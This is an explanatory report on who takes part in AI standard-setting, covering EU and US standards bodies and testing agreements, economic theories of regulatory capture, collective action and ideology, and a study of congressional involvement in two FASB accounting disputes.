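# What drives participation in AI standard-setting: ideology, lobbying and the technical character of the debate

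## What is AI standard-setting, and how can outsiders take part?

AI standard-setting means writing the rules, thresholds, test methods and duties that AI developers must meet or have promised to meet. Much of it happens outside parliaments. Engineers draft test methods in committees, officials publish guidelines and collect comments on them, companies sign testing agreements with governments, and judges decide what a careful developer should have done.

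In the narrow sense, a standard is a document, which the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), a private body that unites national standards organisations, calls "a formula that describes the best way of doing something". *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* (Fort, 2024) also gives a looser definition, "a variety of rules and norms in everyday use". AI policy needs the looser definition because a legal threshold or a company's pledge can influence a developer as strongly as an ISO document can. Some standards define vocabulary, some set out how a company should organise its risk management, and others specify how to measure a product, what score it must reach or how it connects to other products.

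### How a standard acquires force

Most standards are not binding when they are published. The simplest way to make them binding is to pass a law. Under the European Union's AI Act, a company that engages in a prohibited practice such as social scoring risks a fine of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026). Since August 2026, the European Commission, the EU's executive, has also been able to fine providers of general-purpose models.

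Presumption of conformity is a less familiar route. Since 1985, many EU product laws have stated only "essential requirements" and left the technical detail to harmonised standards, which recognised European standards bodies write at the Commission's request. Once the Commission cites such a standard in the EU's Official Journal, a company that follows it is automatically presumed to comply with the matching part of the law, as the Commission explained in a reply to the European Ombudsman. The first harmonised standard for the AI Act, EN 18286, covers quality management systems, and providers who apply it gain the presumption for Article 17 of the Act, according to Arthur Cox's *Horizon Scanner* (2026). Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* lists 14 October 2026 as the date it took effect. Other standards for the Act are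 late. Legislators have postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028, and Legal 500 notes that they gave the missing standards as one reason.

Contracts can also make voluntary guidance binding. A government can make a test a condition of buying software. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a science agency that writes technical guidelines, has an agreement with the federal purchasing agency to support AI evaluation during purchasing. Private parties may use the same documents. *NIST Releases Draft Framework For AI Cybersecurity, Solicits Public Comment*, a commentary by lawyers on Mondaq, describes a nonbinding NIST draft as an early sign of what auditors, business partners and plaintiffs will regard as reasonable care.

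A public pledge is the lightest form of standard-setting. Six companies promised, under an accord with the White House, to hire outside safety auditors by 31 December 2026, as Stan reported in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (2026). A firm that breaks such a promise mainly risks its reputation and the government's goodwill. The same idea can be pursued through several channels at once. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) finds outside assessment in state and federal bills, executive actions and industry proposals.

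### Evaluations, compute reporting and liability

An evaluation is a test of what a model can do or how it behaves. It is like a car crash test, in which somebody has to choose the speed, the barrier and the dummy before the result means anything.

Compute reporting is a developer's duty to declare a large training run, in which computers process huge amounts of data to build a model. It works like the EU customs rule that travellers entering with €10,000 or more in cash must declare it, even if the money is legal. The amount of cash is a proxy for what the authorities care about, just as a compute threshold, counted in arithmetic operations, is a proxy for how capable a model may turn out to be.

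Liability rules determine who pays for harm. When a toaster burns down a kitchen, the owner, the shop, the manufacturer and their insurers can all dispute who should pay. An AI model adds more parties to the dispute, since one company may train the model, a second may build it into a product, and a customer may then use the product in a way that neither company foresaw.

### The channels

Participation means visible involvement in standard-setting through a committee seat, a comment, a bill's sponsorship, a public statement, a lobbying contact or a campaign donation. These channels vary a great deal in how hard they are to enter and how much of a record they leave.

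Standards committees are the slowest, usually revising a standard only every five years. The main international committee for AI is a joint subcommittee of ISO and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). National delegations have equal votes there, so an expert normally joins through a national standards body. Fort points out that ISO and the IEC keep most of their published standards behind a paywall. Funding helps people keep taking part. The European Commission gives the consumer association ANEC an average of €1.37 million a year for standards work of all kinds, but concedes that such groups still struggle with the length and cost of the process.

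Researchers can later find little information about the participants and what they said. On the online platform of JTC 21, the committee that drafts standards for the AI Act, an expert's entry lists the national body that appointed them but not their employer. The code of conduct also forbids participants from attributing unminuted remarks to a person or organisation without consent. Anyone may comment on a finished draft during a public enquiry. The European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026) found no maladministration in how the Commission handled these matters, but encouraged it to press the standards bodies to be more open.

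The NIST AI Consortium is a looser US counterpart to these committees. Its members help write "zero drafts", early versions of standards that then go to private committees. According to MeriTalk's *NIST Renames AI Consortium, Seeks New Members*, it has brought together more than 280 organisations, including state governments, nonprofits and large technology firms. Individuals cannot join. According to NIST's *AI Consortium FAQs*, a member organisation signs a research agreement that names every employee who contributes, even informally. It may describe its membership publicly only in wording that NIST has approved, and opinion articles also need clearance.

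Agency consultations are much easier to enter. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, a draft guide to benchmark tests, invited emails from anyone, in any form, over 60 days. The main barrier is expertise, since the agency wrote the guide mainly for technical staff who run such tests. NIST did not plan to publish the replies, although disclosure rules might still make them public. Other invitations appear in the Federal Register, the US government's gazette, where NIST (2026) placed a request for information in January. Agencies often post the responses to such notices online, which makes them much easier to study.

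In a legislature, only members can sponsor bills and vote. Everyone else has to work through them, using testimony, letters, meetings and suggested wording, which gives an advantage to organisations with permanent staff in the capital. Members' votes and sponsorships are well documented, but lobbying registers record outsiders' activity less completely. The European Environmental Bureau's *No evidence of a scandal* (2026) cites an investigation in which nearly 94% of recorded lobbying encounters on EU data centre policy involved corporate interests. This figure comes second-hand from a campaigning organisation and leaves out unrecorded encounters. A statute can also reserve seats for outsiders once it is in force. The AI Act has an Advisory Forum, and *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the forum's members elected one co-chair for commercial and one for non-commercial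 views in November 2026.

Courts hear parties with a legal claim and sometimes accept supporting briefs from third parties. A case can take years and a lot of lawyers' time, but one judgment may change how a whole system works. Two nonprofits, Public.Resource.Org and Right to Know, sought access to EU harmonised standards, and in March 2024 the EU's Court of Justice held that an overriding public interest justified disclosure because the standards form part of EU law. The European Commission reads the ruling narrowly, arguing that drafts and minutes stay closed because they have no legal effect yet. Researchers can study the filings and judgments from a case, unless the parties settle in private.

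Direct agreements between governments and firms have the narrowest door, since a company needs a model worth testing. In May 2026 NIST's testing office, then the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI that let officials examine models before release. The office had by then completed more than 40 evaluations, often on versions with weakened safeguards, according to Edwards (2026), in *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies*. The public record is whatever the parties leave in view. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reports that the Commerce Department took down its web section on these agreements the same month, and that in June the administration stopped the office from publishing its assessments. The stop was either partial or short. The office's current page, NIST's *Center for Advancing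 Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, carries an assessment of a Chinese model released in mid-June. ("Super intelligence", or SI, is the Trump administration's official term for AI.)

Campaign spending requires almost no technical knowledge. In the United States, individuals and companies may give unlimited sums to super PACs, committees that campaign independently of candidates and report their donors to the Federal Election Commission. Researchers can see the amounts and dates of donations, but not the original donor when money passes through certain nonprofits. The filings are also weak evidence of motive, because donations go toward electing a candidate rather than passing a specific provision.

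### Participation and influence

A participant has influence if the result would have been different without them. CAISI shows that an organization can take part and still have little influence. When the US government imposed export controls on Anthropic's models Mythos and Fable in 2026, CAISI employed some of the strongest technical people in Washington and had apparently tested the technology only days earlier. By Transformer's account, its findings seem to have counted for little, and the decision came out of a struggle among officials and business leaders with access to the president.

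A large employer may also get the rule it wants without attending a single meeting, because officials anticipate its objections. So a headcount cannot show who prevailed. Corporate lobbyists who fill 94% of the recorded meetings may be winning, or they may have come in such numbers because they were losing. To tell which, a researcher needs to know what each side wanted at the start, how the text changed between drafts, and whether it would have changed anyway. Researchers can't see the drafts or what each side requested, because the committee papers are confidential and the comments are unpublished.

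### Technical and consequence-laden debates

Debates over standards can be technical, concerning methods, definitions and measurements, or they can concern consequences: who gains, who pays or who suffers harm. Non-experts can follow the debates about consequences but struggle with the technical ones. Research on accounting rules has linked this difference to which politicians take part. Ideology drew them into debates about consequences, while commercial ties mattered more once the argument turned technical. This finding is hard to apply to AI because the same rule can often be debated in both ways.

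"Uplift" is the amount a model adds to what a person could do without it. Suppose a rule bars the release of any model that raises novices' success at a hazardous laboratory task by more than 10 percentage points. Testers give 100 people a web browser and another 100 the browser plus the model. Thirty of the first group succeed and 42 of the second. The measured gain is 12 points, but with groups this small the 95% margin of error is about 13 points, so the true gain could be anywhere from zero to 25 points.

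A regulator who goes by the measured gain blocks the model. If the regulator must first show with statistical confidence that the gain exceeds 10 points, the model goes on sale. If the developer must show with the same confidence that the gain is below 10, the model stays off the market. Few outsiders will join the discussion if specialists frame it in terms of sample sizes and confidence intervals, but any legislator or newspaper reader can have a view on who should bear the risk when the evidence is unclear.

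Hadfield and Clark (2026) argue in *Regulatory Markets* that many, perhaps most, choices in AI regulation are value-laden in this way. They write that legislatures lack the skill to turn their aims into technical requirements, and that handing the job to industry standards bodies leaves private actors to make public trade-offs. Clark works for Anthropic, which has a stake in such rules, but one can accept the pair's account of the problem without accepting their proposed solution, a market of government-licensed private regulators.

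European standards bodies already use the two vocabularies for the same standard. *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026), from CEN-CENELEC, which wrote the standard, describes requirements for defining, implementing and maintaining a quality management system. CEN-CENELEC's notice *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026), which highlights ANEC's part in the drafting, says the standard means "stronger safeguards against unsafe, unfair or misleading AI".

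### The main bodies in late 2026

Few of these bodies can compel anyone to comply. The first government AI safety institutes had no regulatory powers (Araujo, Fort and Guest, 2024, *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes*), and their British and American successors still have none. The newest American document below, the draft in NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), is open for comment until 22 February 2027.

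| Body | What it produces | Recent example | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC subcommittee SC 42 | Voluntary international standards | ISO/IEC 42001, on AI management systems (2023) | Fort; European Commission |
| CEN and CENELEC | European standards, including harmonised ones | EN 18286 (2026) | CEN-CENELEC |
| European Commission, with its AI Office | Requests for standards, decisions to cite them, enforcement of the AI Act | Citation of EN 18286 (October 2026) | Arthur Cox; Digital Policy Alert |
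| AI Act Advisory Forum | Advice from commercial and non-commercial members | Second meeting (16 November 2026) | Uuk |
| CAISSI, formerly CAISI, at NIST | Model evaluations, voluntary testing agreements, guidelines | Draft guide on measuring uplift (24 November 2026) | NIST; NIST |
| NIST AI Consortium | Early drafts of standards, documentation templates | Six task groups, with work due to resume in August 2026 | NIST |
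| UK AI Security Institute | Model evaluations and research | Vulnerabilities listed in OpenAI's and Anthropic's model reports (2026) | Transformer |

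## Why would ideology, commercial interest or technical difficulty decide who takes part?

Taking part in standard-setting requires time, money and expertise, and most of the people who will live with the rules never do it. Economists and political scientists have several explanations for who takes part. They developed them by studying railways, trucking, farm lobbies and accounting, so each needs some adapting before it can be used to predict anything about AI.

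### Public interest theory

The oldest view is that governments regulate because the public wants a remedy for market failures such as monopoly and pollution. The legal scholar Richard Posner (1974), in *Theories of Economic Regulation*, traced this view to two assumptions: that markets work badly when left alone, and that regulation costs next to nothing. If the view were right, governments would mainly regulate industries that have few competitors or that harm outsiders. Posner concluded that they do not, based on some fifteen years of research, mostly by economists. He wrote that few serious students of air travel believed anything particular to the industry required officials to fix prices and limit entry, and he thought the same of trucking and taxis.

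Defenders of the theory replied that agencies had good aims but were poorly managed. But the regulated firms had often asked for the regulation. Railways backed the first Interstate Commerce Act, which banned price discrimination, because discrimination was undermining their cartels. AT&T pressed US states to regulate telephone service to end competition. Posner conceded that these cases don't settle the matter, since other groups supported the same laws.

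He also thought the theory lacked a mechanism. Economists can explain step by step how self-interested buyers and sellers end up allocating goods well. There is no comparable explanation of how a shared idea of the public good becomes law, particularly when a policy may harm 49% of voters far more than it helps the other 51%.

Public interest theory implies that officials and citizens will take part in AI standard-setting in the greatest numbers where a model could do the most harm, regardless of who stands to profit from the rule.

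### Capture

The Chicago economist George Stigler, in *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), treated regulation as something an industry buys. Only the state can compel people, and he listed four uses an industry might have for this power: winning subsidies, keeping out new rivals, holding back substitutes (butter producers want to suppress margarine) and fixing prices. A political party wants votes and resources in return. Ordinary voters lose too little from each deal to make learning about it worthwhile.

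Stigler argued that the American oil industry had obtained import quotas instead of cash because refiners would have had to share the cash with every newcomer, while a quota protected those already in the industry. From this he hypothesised that any industry with enough political power will try to control entry. He noted that the Civil Aeronautics Board had not allowed a single new trunk airline since its creation in 1938.

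Stigler tested the theory on truck weight limits, which every US state had by the early 1930s. Railways wanted low limits where they competed with trucks, which was on short hauls, and farmers who owned trucks wanted high ones. Limits were looser where farms had more trucks, where the average rail journey was longer and where the roads were better. These three variables explained about half of the variation between states for four-wheel trucks but only a quarter for six-wheel trucks. Texas and Louisiana openly favoured railways by limiting trucks that served two or more railway stations to 7,000 pounds, while trucks that served only one could carry 14,000. Stigler's second test, on when states began to license occupations such as barbers and dentists, gave weaker results, and he admitted that over half of his estimates were statistically insignificant.

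This theory is now usually called capture, although Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, “The Theory of Economic Regulation”* that the phrase "regulatory capture" never occurs in Stigler's article. According to an anniversary essay in ProMarket, Stigler overclaims when he says that industries acquire regulation "as a rule". His article already includes some qualifications, such as the example of oil import quotas. The smallest refiners got quotas equal to 11.4% of their daily input and the largest only 3.8%, because small firms have more influence in politics than in a market.

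Sam Peltzman, another Chicago economist, built such limits into the theory in 1976. In his model, a politician gains support from producers as their profits rise and loses support from consumers as prices rise. The politician raises the price until a further increase would lose as much support as it gained. That point lies between the competitive price and the monopoly price, so the industry earns more than it would under competition, but seldom the full monopoly profit.

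Peltzman later softened the theory further. He accepts that a regulation may do good on balance and still reduce competition, according to Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022). Large drug companies can bear the cost of proving a medicine safe much more easily than small ones, and many small banks closed because of the costs of the Dodd-Frank reforms of 2010. This complicates any study of AI, because a leading developer could benefit from a rule it never asked for.

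Later events also fit Stigler's theory poorly. Within a decade of his writing, Congress had deregulated the airlines and most of trucking, so scattered customers had prevailed over concentrated incumbents. Posner had already noticed that the idea of capture fails when one agency oversees rival industries. The Interstate Commerce Commission regulated railways, truckers and barges, and the idea could not predict which it would favour. An AI regulator faces a similar mix of rivals, including companies that train models, companies that build products on them, and companies that give their models away.

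### Why small groups organise

Capture requires somebody to organise the industry, and Mancur Olson's *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) explains why this is difficult. If a new law would benefit every member of a large group, each member gets the benefit whether or not they helped to win it, and one member's contribution hardly alters the chance of winning. Rational, self-interested members therefore leave the work to others, and the group doesn't act even when all its members want the law.

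Small groups partly avoid this problem because one member's share of the benefit may be large enough to justify the whole effort. Olson thought this explained much of business's political strength. Most industries consist of a few firms, while workers, consumers and farmers number in the thousands or millions. Of 421 trade associations in metal products, 153 had fewer than 20 members. Even small groups do less than would be best for them, and the largest member tends to pay for the rest, which Olson called the "exploitation" of the great by the small.

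He saw business as a whole as a large, poorly organised group, and did not conclude that it always wins. The National Association of Manufacturers had a few thousand members, about 5% of whom supplied half the money, and people in Washington sometimes thought its support would doom a cause. In later research that supports his view, Mark Smith examined more than two thousand issues on which the US Chamber of Commerce took a position and found that it tended to lose unless public opinion was on its side. American Affairs attributes this result to the fact that the issues that unite business are often ones voters notice too.

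Large groups can organise if they offer members something that outsiders cannot have. American farmers who joined a county Farm Bureau in its early years got priority access to a government-paid agricultural adviser. By 1921 the national federation had 466,000 members. It then took on new political and commercial work, critics objected to the public subsidy, and an agreement limited how much advisers could work only for members. Lobbying success had never been the reason people kept paying dues, and by 1933 membership had fallen to 163,000 even though the federation was winning laws that farmers wanted.

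### Ideology

Some people campaign for causes that bring them no material gain, and Olson admitted that his theory was not much use for studying religious or philanthropic groups. Posner reports a possible explanation from the economist Ronald Coase. Shoppers can follow self-interest with a clear conscience because most market transactions leave society better off, but citizens who vote to exploit other people have to face what that means and may refuse.

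In 1984 the economists Joseph Kalt and Mark Zupan published a study of US Senate votes on strip-mining controls, where it is fairly clear which states gain and which lose. They found that senators' ideology, judged from their other votes, helped explain how they voted on these controls, even after allowing for their states' economic interests.

The political scientists Keith Poole and Howard Rosenthal measured ideology by assigning each legislator a position on a line, chosen so that legislators mostly vote for whichever alternative is nearer to them. On an invented scale, for example, −1 means strong support for government intervention and +1 means strong opposition. A member at 0.6 would probably vote against a bill at −0.4 if the existing law were at 0.3, because the bill is 1.0 away and the existing law only 0.3.

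An ideology score does not show where the ideology comes from. Bischof, Daske and Sextroh (2020) note in *Why Do Politicians Intervene in Accounting Regulation?* that it could be a personal conviction or a signal to a particular electorate. The score can also reflect commercial interests. If researchers calculate it from votes, a senator who always votes the way the local coal industry wants will appear to have firm ideological principles.

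Ideology also matters more on some questions than on others. Congressional votes on Superfund, the American programme for cleaning up toxic waste, followed members' environmental and liberal views at least as closely as any narrow self-interest. But environmental ideology did not explain the vote on a Clean Air Act amendment that protected producers of high-sulphur coal and was not presented as improving the air. Ideology can guide legislators only when they can see where a proposal falls on the ideological spectrum. This is clear for a ban on releasing dangerous models but not for a choice between two confidence intervals.

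### Low salience, thin markets and too much information

In *Quiet politics and business power*, Pepper Culpepper (2011) compared the rules on hostile takeovers in several countries to examine how much public attention matters. Takeovers can cost thousands of people their jobs, yet voters rarely follow the rules, so parties and legislatures mostly stay away and organised managers get their way. Culpepper attributes this to managers' lobbying capacity and legislators' deference, and much less to campaign donations. Managers also know more about their companies than policymakers do, which *Quiet politics* (2011), an essay on the book, treats as their most fundamental advantage. His summary, quoted in *Quiet Politics and the power of business*, is that "business power goes down as political salience goes up". About ten years later, Culpepper concluded that populism had made politics noisier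 but that this quiet kind of lobbying "seems alive and well".

Low salience and technical difficulty are easy to confuse because they often occur together. But a vote on who chairs a committee is simple to understand and gets almost no public attention, while a dispute over how to test a vaccine can be highly technical and still lead the evening news. Culpepper's theory is mainly about attention, whereas Karthik Ramanna, who studies accounting rules, was more concerned with knowledge.

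Ramanna's thin political market is an area of rule-making where the necessary expertise comes from working in the regulated industry. The people who have it also have a stake in the result, and few others can follow the argument well enough to object. Bischof and colleagues quote another accounting scholar, Stephen Zeff, who says that members of Congress and their staff "typically know nothing, and could not care less, about accounting standards". A rich foundation could overcome Olson's problem by paying for a campaign. Ramanna's problem would be harder to overcome, because the foundation would have to hire people who learned the subject at the regulated companies and may hope to return there.

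Wendy Wagner, a scholar of administrative law, described in 2010 how participants can make a subject harder than it needs to be. American agencies have to consider the comments they receive, and a court may strike down a rule if they ignore an important one, but the law puts no comparable limit on how much anyone may submit. A firm with enough staff can therefore send in a mass of detailed material that the agency must work through. Other groups must read it too if they want to answer, and some will give up. Wagner called this information capture, and it can happen without bribes or false statements. Researchers can test her argument using comment records, which show who filed what and how long it was.

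### A common inequality

All of these explanations, apart from public interest theory, can be written as claims about one simple decision. An actor joins a debate if

pB + V > C

Here p is the chance that the actor's own effort changes the rule, B is the actor's material stake in the change, V is the value the actor places on a principle, and C is the cost of taking part. B is multiplied by p because the actor gets B only if the rule changes. V is not multiplied by p because people may find it worthwhile to stand up for a principle even when they lose.

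In an invented example, a firm has $100 million at stake and a 5% chance of changing the rule, and taking part costs $1 million. Its expected gain is $5 million, so it joins. A civic group has no material stake but values the principle at $0.3 million. It stays out of a technical debate that also costs $1 million to enter, but joins if the same question is debated in plain terms and taking part costs only $0.1 million.

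The firm takes part in both debates. Commercial interests make up all the participants in the technical debate but only half in the plain one, even though the firm is no more eager to take part in the technical debate and spends no more on it. A finding that special interests "dominate" technical debates may therefore mean only that others don't take part.

Olson's argument fits the same formula. Suppose that a rule would bring an industry $600 million. If 6 firms share it equally, each has $100 million at stake and an expected gain of $5 million from lobbying, as before. If 600 firms share it, each has $1 million at stake and expects to gain $50,000, so none of them will spend $1 million on lobbying. With these values of p and C, a firm needs a stake of more than $20 million, so lobbying stops once 30 or more equal firms share the benefit. The 600 firms could split the cost for less than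 $1,700 each, and each would expect to gain far more than it paid. But a single firm that keeps its $1,700 hardly changes the chance of success, so each firm is still tempted not to contribute.

Having only a few firms does not fully prevent free-riding. Once five of the six firms are lobbying, the sixth may add only half a percentage point to the chance of success. Its expected gain is then $0.5 million, and it does better to let the others pay.

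Having few incumbents should therefore lead to more lobbying for a common goal, provided their interests align. If three developers would gain $100 million from a compute threshold and the other three would lose as much, all six still have a reason to take part, but they will work against each other, and the inequality does not predict who will win.

Counting meetings can't measure influence in other cases either. Press coverage of a rule might cut the firm's chance of changing it from 5% to 2%, but also prompt a much harsher version that raises the amount the firm has at stake from $100 million to $500 million. Its expected gain from lobbying would then double from $5 million to $10 million. Culpepper would be right that attention had weakened the firm, but a researcher who counted meetings might well see more of its lobbyists than before.

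The formula's weakness is V, because an analyst who sees a group take part at a loss can always say that V must have been large. No observation could then prove the theory wrong, so researchers have to measure principle separately, for instance from votes on unrelated bills. Some groups that look principled, such as the consumer association ANEC, also have part of C paid by someone else.

### Capture in AI

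Gregory Dickinson (2026), in *Law Proofing the Future*, applies Stigler and Olson to technology. The benefits of a badly designed restriction go to a few large companies while its costs are spread over everyone else, so he expects firms such as Google and Facebook to shape the rules meant to constrain them. He proposes relying on courts and general law instead of new statutes. His forecast is based on theory and history, and readers who distrust regulation will find it easier to accept.

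In 2024 Kevin Wei and colleagues asked 17 experts how the AI industry might capture policy in the United States. Fifteen named agenda-setting, meaning influence over which problems policymakers discuss. Thirteen named advocacy, ten the capture of academic research, and nine the management of information. They worried mainly that capture would lead to no regulation, weak regulation, or regulation that favoured some goals over others. Such interviews record informed suspicions and can't establish how often capture happens, but they suggest that people close to the subject fear something different from Stigler's cartels, in which an industry wants to be regulated.

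Rui-Jie Yew and Brian Judge argued in 2025 that companies can influence the law through the safety techniques they develop. A developer that publishes an evaluation method or an alignment technique gives officials a ready-made way to define the problem, and may steer them toward voluntary standards that industry controls. This would be a form of participation that attendance lists don't record. Yew and Judge's argument concerns the effects of these techniques in the legal system. Companies' motives need separate evidence, because a company that sincerely wanted safer models would also publish its methods.

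Dean Ball, an American policy analyst, objects to this whole line of thought on the grounds that technology firms have seldom lobbied for rules that keep rivals out. If he is right, the strong form of Stigler's theory fails in this industry, because Stigler expected every industry with enough political power to seek control over entry. A weaker form would still hold, because the inequality applies to stopping rules as well as obtaining them. A firm that would save $100 million by stopping a rule has as much reason to lobby as one that would earn $100 million by obtaining it. For the same reason, the experts' fear of weak regulation is compatible with Ball's objection.

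Rules can still end up burdening small firms without anyone planning it. Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, observes that a fixed threshold for frontier models covers more developers as the technology advances, eventually including smaller firms that may be unable to comply. He also sees an advantage in the small number of companies at the frontier, because it makes them easy to keep track of in law. By Olson's reasoning, a group this small can also organise easily.

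### What the evidence has to test

The explanations overlap, but they lead to different expectations about AI.

| Explanation | Expected pattern in AI standard-setting | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Public interest | Most participation where the potential harm is greatest | Participation follows firms' stakes, and some grave risks attract almost nobody |
| Capture | Leading developers seek rules that burden newcomers | They mostly seek lighter rules, or none, for everyone |
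| Collective action | A few large developers take part far more than small firms and users, and act jointly when their interests agree | Small firms and users turn up in large numbers without outside funding |
| Ideology | Legislators divide by party or voting record once the consequences are plain | They divide by donations or local industry instead |
| Quiet politics | Developers get their way less often as public attention grows | They win just as often under heavy press coverage |
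| Thin political markets | Industry specialists fill the technical committees | Many experts without a stake take part in technical work |
| Information capture | Long and complex industry filings drive other groups out | Other groups keep taking part however much industry files |

Ideology and commercial interest are the hardest pair to separate. Bischof and colleagues point out that firms prefer to donate to politicians who already agree with them, so a legislator who opposes an AI bill and takes money from AI companies may be following either principle or money. A single vote can't show which. It is easier to tell when a debate changes character while the politicians and their donors stay the same, as has happened twice in accounting.

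## What did two accounting disputes show about politicians and interest groups?

Both disputes concerned the Financial Accounting Standards Board (FASB), a private body of specialists that writes accounting rules for American companies. Members of Congress usually ignore its work, but in 2003 many tried to stop it from making companies count stock options as a cost, and in 2008 and 2009 many pressed it to let banks report higher values for their assets. Each dispute peaked twice, and mostly the same politicians took part both times, but the argument changed. Bischof and colleagues used that change to separate the influence of ideology from that of commercial ties.

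### Bank assets and bailouts

Under fair value accounting, or "mark-to-market", a company reports an asset at the price it would fetch today, whatever the company paid for it. Suppose a bank holds $100 million of mortgage securities and owes its depositors $92 million. Its capital is the difference, $8 million, and its regulator requires at least $6 million. If the market price of the securities drops to $95 million, the bank's capital drops to $3 million. It must then raise money, sell assets or face action from its regulator, even if every homeowner is still paying. If the bank may keep reporting the securities at $100 million, its reported capital stays at $8 million and it still meets the requirement.

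In the fall of 2008 hardly anyone was buying such securities. Critics of the rule said it made banks sell into a collapsing market, pushing prices down further. The rule also mattered to conservatives in Congress because the government was asking for authority to rescue banks with public money, and a bank that could report more capital might not need rescuing. Michele Bachmann, a Republican from Minnesota, wanted to suspend mark-to-market accounting as part of a plan to have Wall Street "bail itself out". The House rejected the bailout bill on 29 September and passed a revised version on 3 October. The revised bill let the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US securities markets, suspend fair value accounting.

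The SEC did not use that power. Its staff studied fair value accounting for Congress and reported in December that it did not appear to have played a meaningful role in the year's bank failures (SEC, *Congressionally-Mandated Study Says Improve, Do Not Suspend, Fair Value Accounting Standards*, 2008). The staff recommended clearer guidance on matters such as how to tell when a market has become inactive.

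By the second peak, in March and April 2009, the bailout was law and the argument had moved to how FASB should reword the rule. One example is a hearing on 12 March, transcribed in the House Committee on Financial Services' *Mark-to-Market Accounting* (2009). Paul Kanjorski, the Democrat who chaired it, complained that a bank in Atlanta had to book a loss of $87.3 million although it expected to lose $44,000 in payments, starting in about 15 years. He warned that Congress would act if FASB did not. FASB relaxed the rule three weeks later.

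### Stock options and executive pay

A stock option gives an employee the right to buy the company's shares later at a price fixed now. If that price is $10 and the share rises to $30, the option is worth $20, though the company has paid no cash. Until the dispute, American companies could choose whether to record options as an expense. In March 2003 FASB began work on a rule that would probably require it. Technology firms, which used options heavily, objected that the rule would lower their reported profits and make recruiting harder.

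Two Californians, the Democrat Anna Eshoo and the Republican David Dreier, responded with a bill, H.R. 1372, to block any such rule for three years. It never came to a vote. Over the following months companies reported lower profits without cutting executives' pay, and shareholder activists and newspapers took up the subject. In November 2003 the Republican Richard Baker introduced a different bill, H.R. 3574, which required companies to expense options only for their five highest-paid executives. This gave liberals who disliked high executive pay some reason to sign on. The House passed an amended version by 312 votes to 111 in July 2004.

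Companies eventually had to expense their options. At the 2009 hearing, Barney Frank, who had opposed interfering with FASB over options, told its chairman that the doomsday predictions had not come true.

The large public question came first in the fair value dispute and second in the stock option dispute. This difference in order strengthens the comparison, because a pattern that appears in both disputes can't be the result of politicians losing interest as a debate drags on.

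### Measuring participation, ideology and money

No vote in Congress settled the fair value question, so Bischof and colleagues searched speeches, press releases, interviews, letters and bills from September 2008 to April 2009. They found 503 public statements by 139 of the 434 House members in their sample. Among those 139 members, 134 criticised fair value accounting, and 109 of the critics were Republicans. For stock options, they counted each bill's sponsors. Of 430 members, 111 sponsored the first bill and 131 sponsored the second. Sponsorship is the cleaner measure because sponsoring a bill commits a politician to more than a remark in an interview does.

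They measured ideology with DW-NOMINATE, the best-known version of Poole and Rosenthal's voting scores. Voteview's *About the project*, from the academic team that maintains the scores, compares them to a road map on which legislators with similar voting records are close together. A computer finds the arrangement that best fits who voted with whom, without any information about which votes are liberal. Scholars then interpret the main dimension, usually as support for or opposition to government intervention in the economy. Scores run from about −1 to +1, and higher scores are more conservative.

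The scores have known weaknesses. In *Ideal Points and American Political Development*, Bateman and Lapinski (2016) criticise the method for collapsing separate policy areas into one "ideology" score, and note that some scholars interpret the main dimension as partisanship. The model also does not account for protest votes. If a left-wing member rejects her own party's bill as too timid, she votes with the conservatives, and her score may move toward theirs. These faults are tolerable for two disputes about markets and government, although it is hard to tell a conservative record from a Republican one in the House of 2008.

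Bischof and colleagues measured commercial ties using donations from political action committees (PACs), the funds through which companies give limited sums to candidates. They divided each member's PAC money from finance by the amount from other industries. A member with $20,000 from finance and $80,000 from other industries scores 25%, and scores can exceed 100%. They treat the donations as a sign of a relationship with an industry, not as payment for a favour.

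### What members said

In fall 2008, 117 House members criticised fair value accounting. Their average ideology score was 0.564, against −0.057 for the rest of the House, and 81% of them voted against the first bailout bill, compared with 42% of the others. Two readers noted the arguments in each of the critics' statements.

The 19 members who called for market-based solutions to the crisis had an average score of 0.800, far to the right even of the other critics. Those who presented the accounting change as an alternative to the bailout were also more conservative than the other critics, though by less. Neither group had unusual ties to finance. The 22 members who made the narrower argument that fair value accounting had specific technical weaknesses, such as making earnings volatile, were no more conservative than other critics. But their PAC money from finance equaled 34.9% of what they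 received from other industries, compared with 17.6% for the other critics.

Banks were unpopular at the time, so nobody openly said the change would be good for them. A member who wanted to help friends in banking needed another argument, and could use a technical one.

The stock option dispute produced the same split. Of the 97 members who spoke about options, the 24 who mentioned limits on executive pay had an average ideology score of −0.171, compared with 0.229 for the others, but their ties to technology firms were typical. The 13 who warned about foreign competition received about twice as much from technology firms, relative to their other PAC donations, as those who did not, but their ideology scores were typical. These comparisons are simple and the groups are small, but chance is unlikely to produce the same split in two disputes five years apart.

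### When they spoke

The argument depends mostly on timing. Of the 117 members who criticised the rule in fall, 28 did so again in spring. The other 89 said nothing further, and 17 members criticised it for the first time.

| | Spoke only in fall 2008 | Spoke only in spring 2009 |
|---|---|---|
| Members | 89 | 17 |
| Average ideology score | 0.535 | −0.001 |
| PAC money from finance, relative to other industries | 16.0% | 42.6% |
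| Average PAC money from finance | $58,413 | $179,302 |

The 17 were a mixture of liberals and conservatives rather than centrists, with scores that averaged −0.001 but varied widely. As a group, they resembled the House members who never spoke, except in how much money they received from finance. The party figures are broadly consistent with this. Thirteen Democrats criticised the rule in fall and 14 in spring, while the number of Republicans who did so dropped from 104 to 31.

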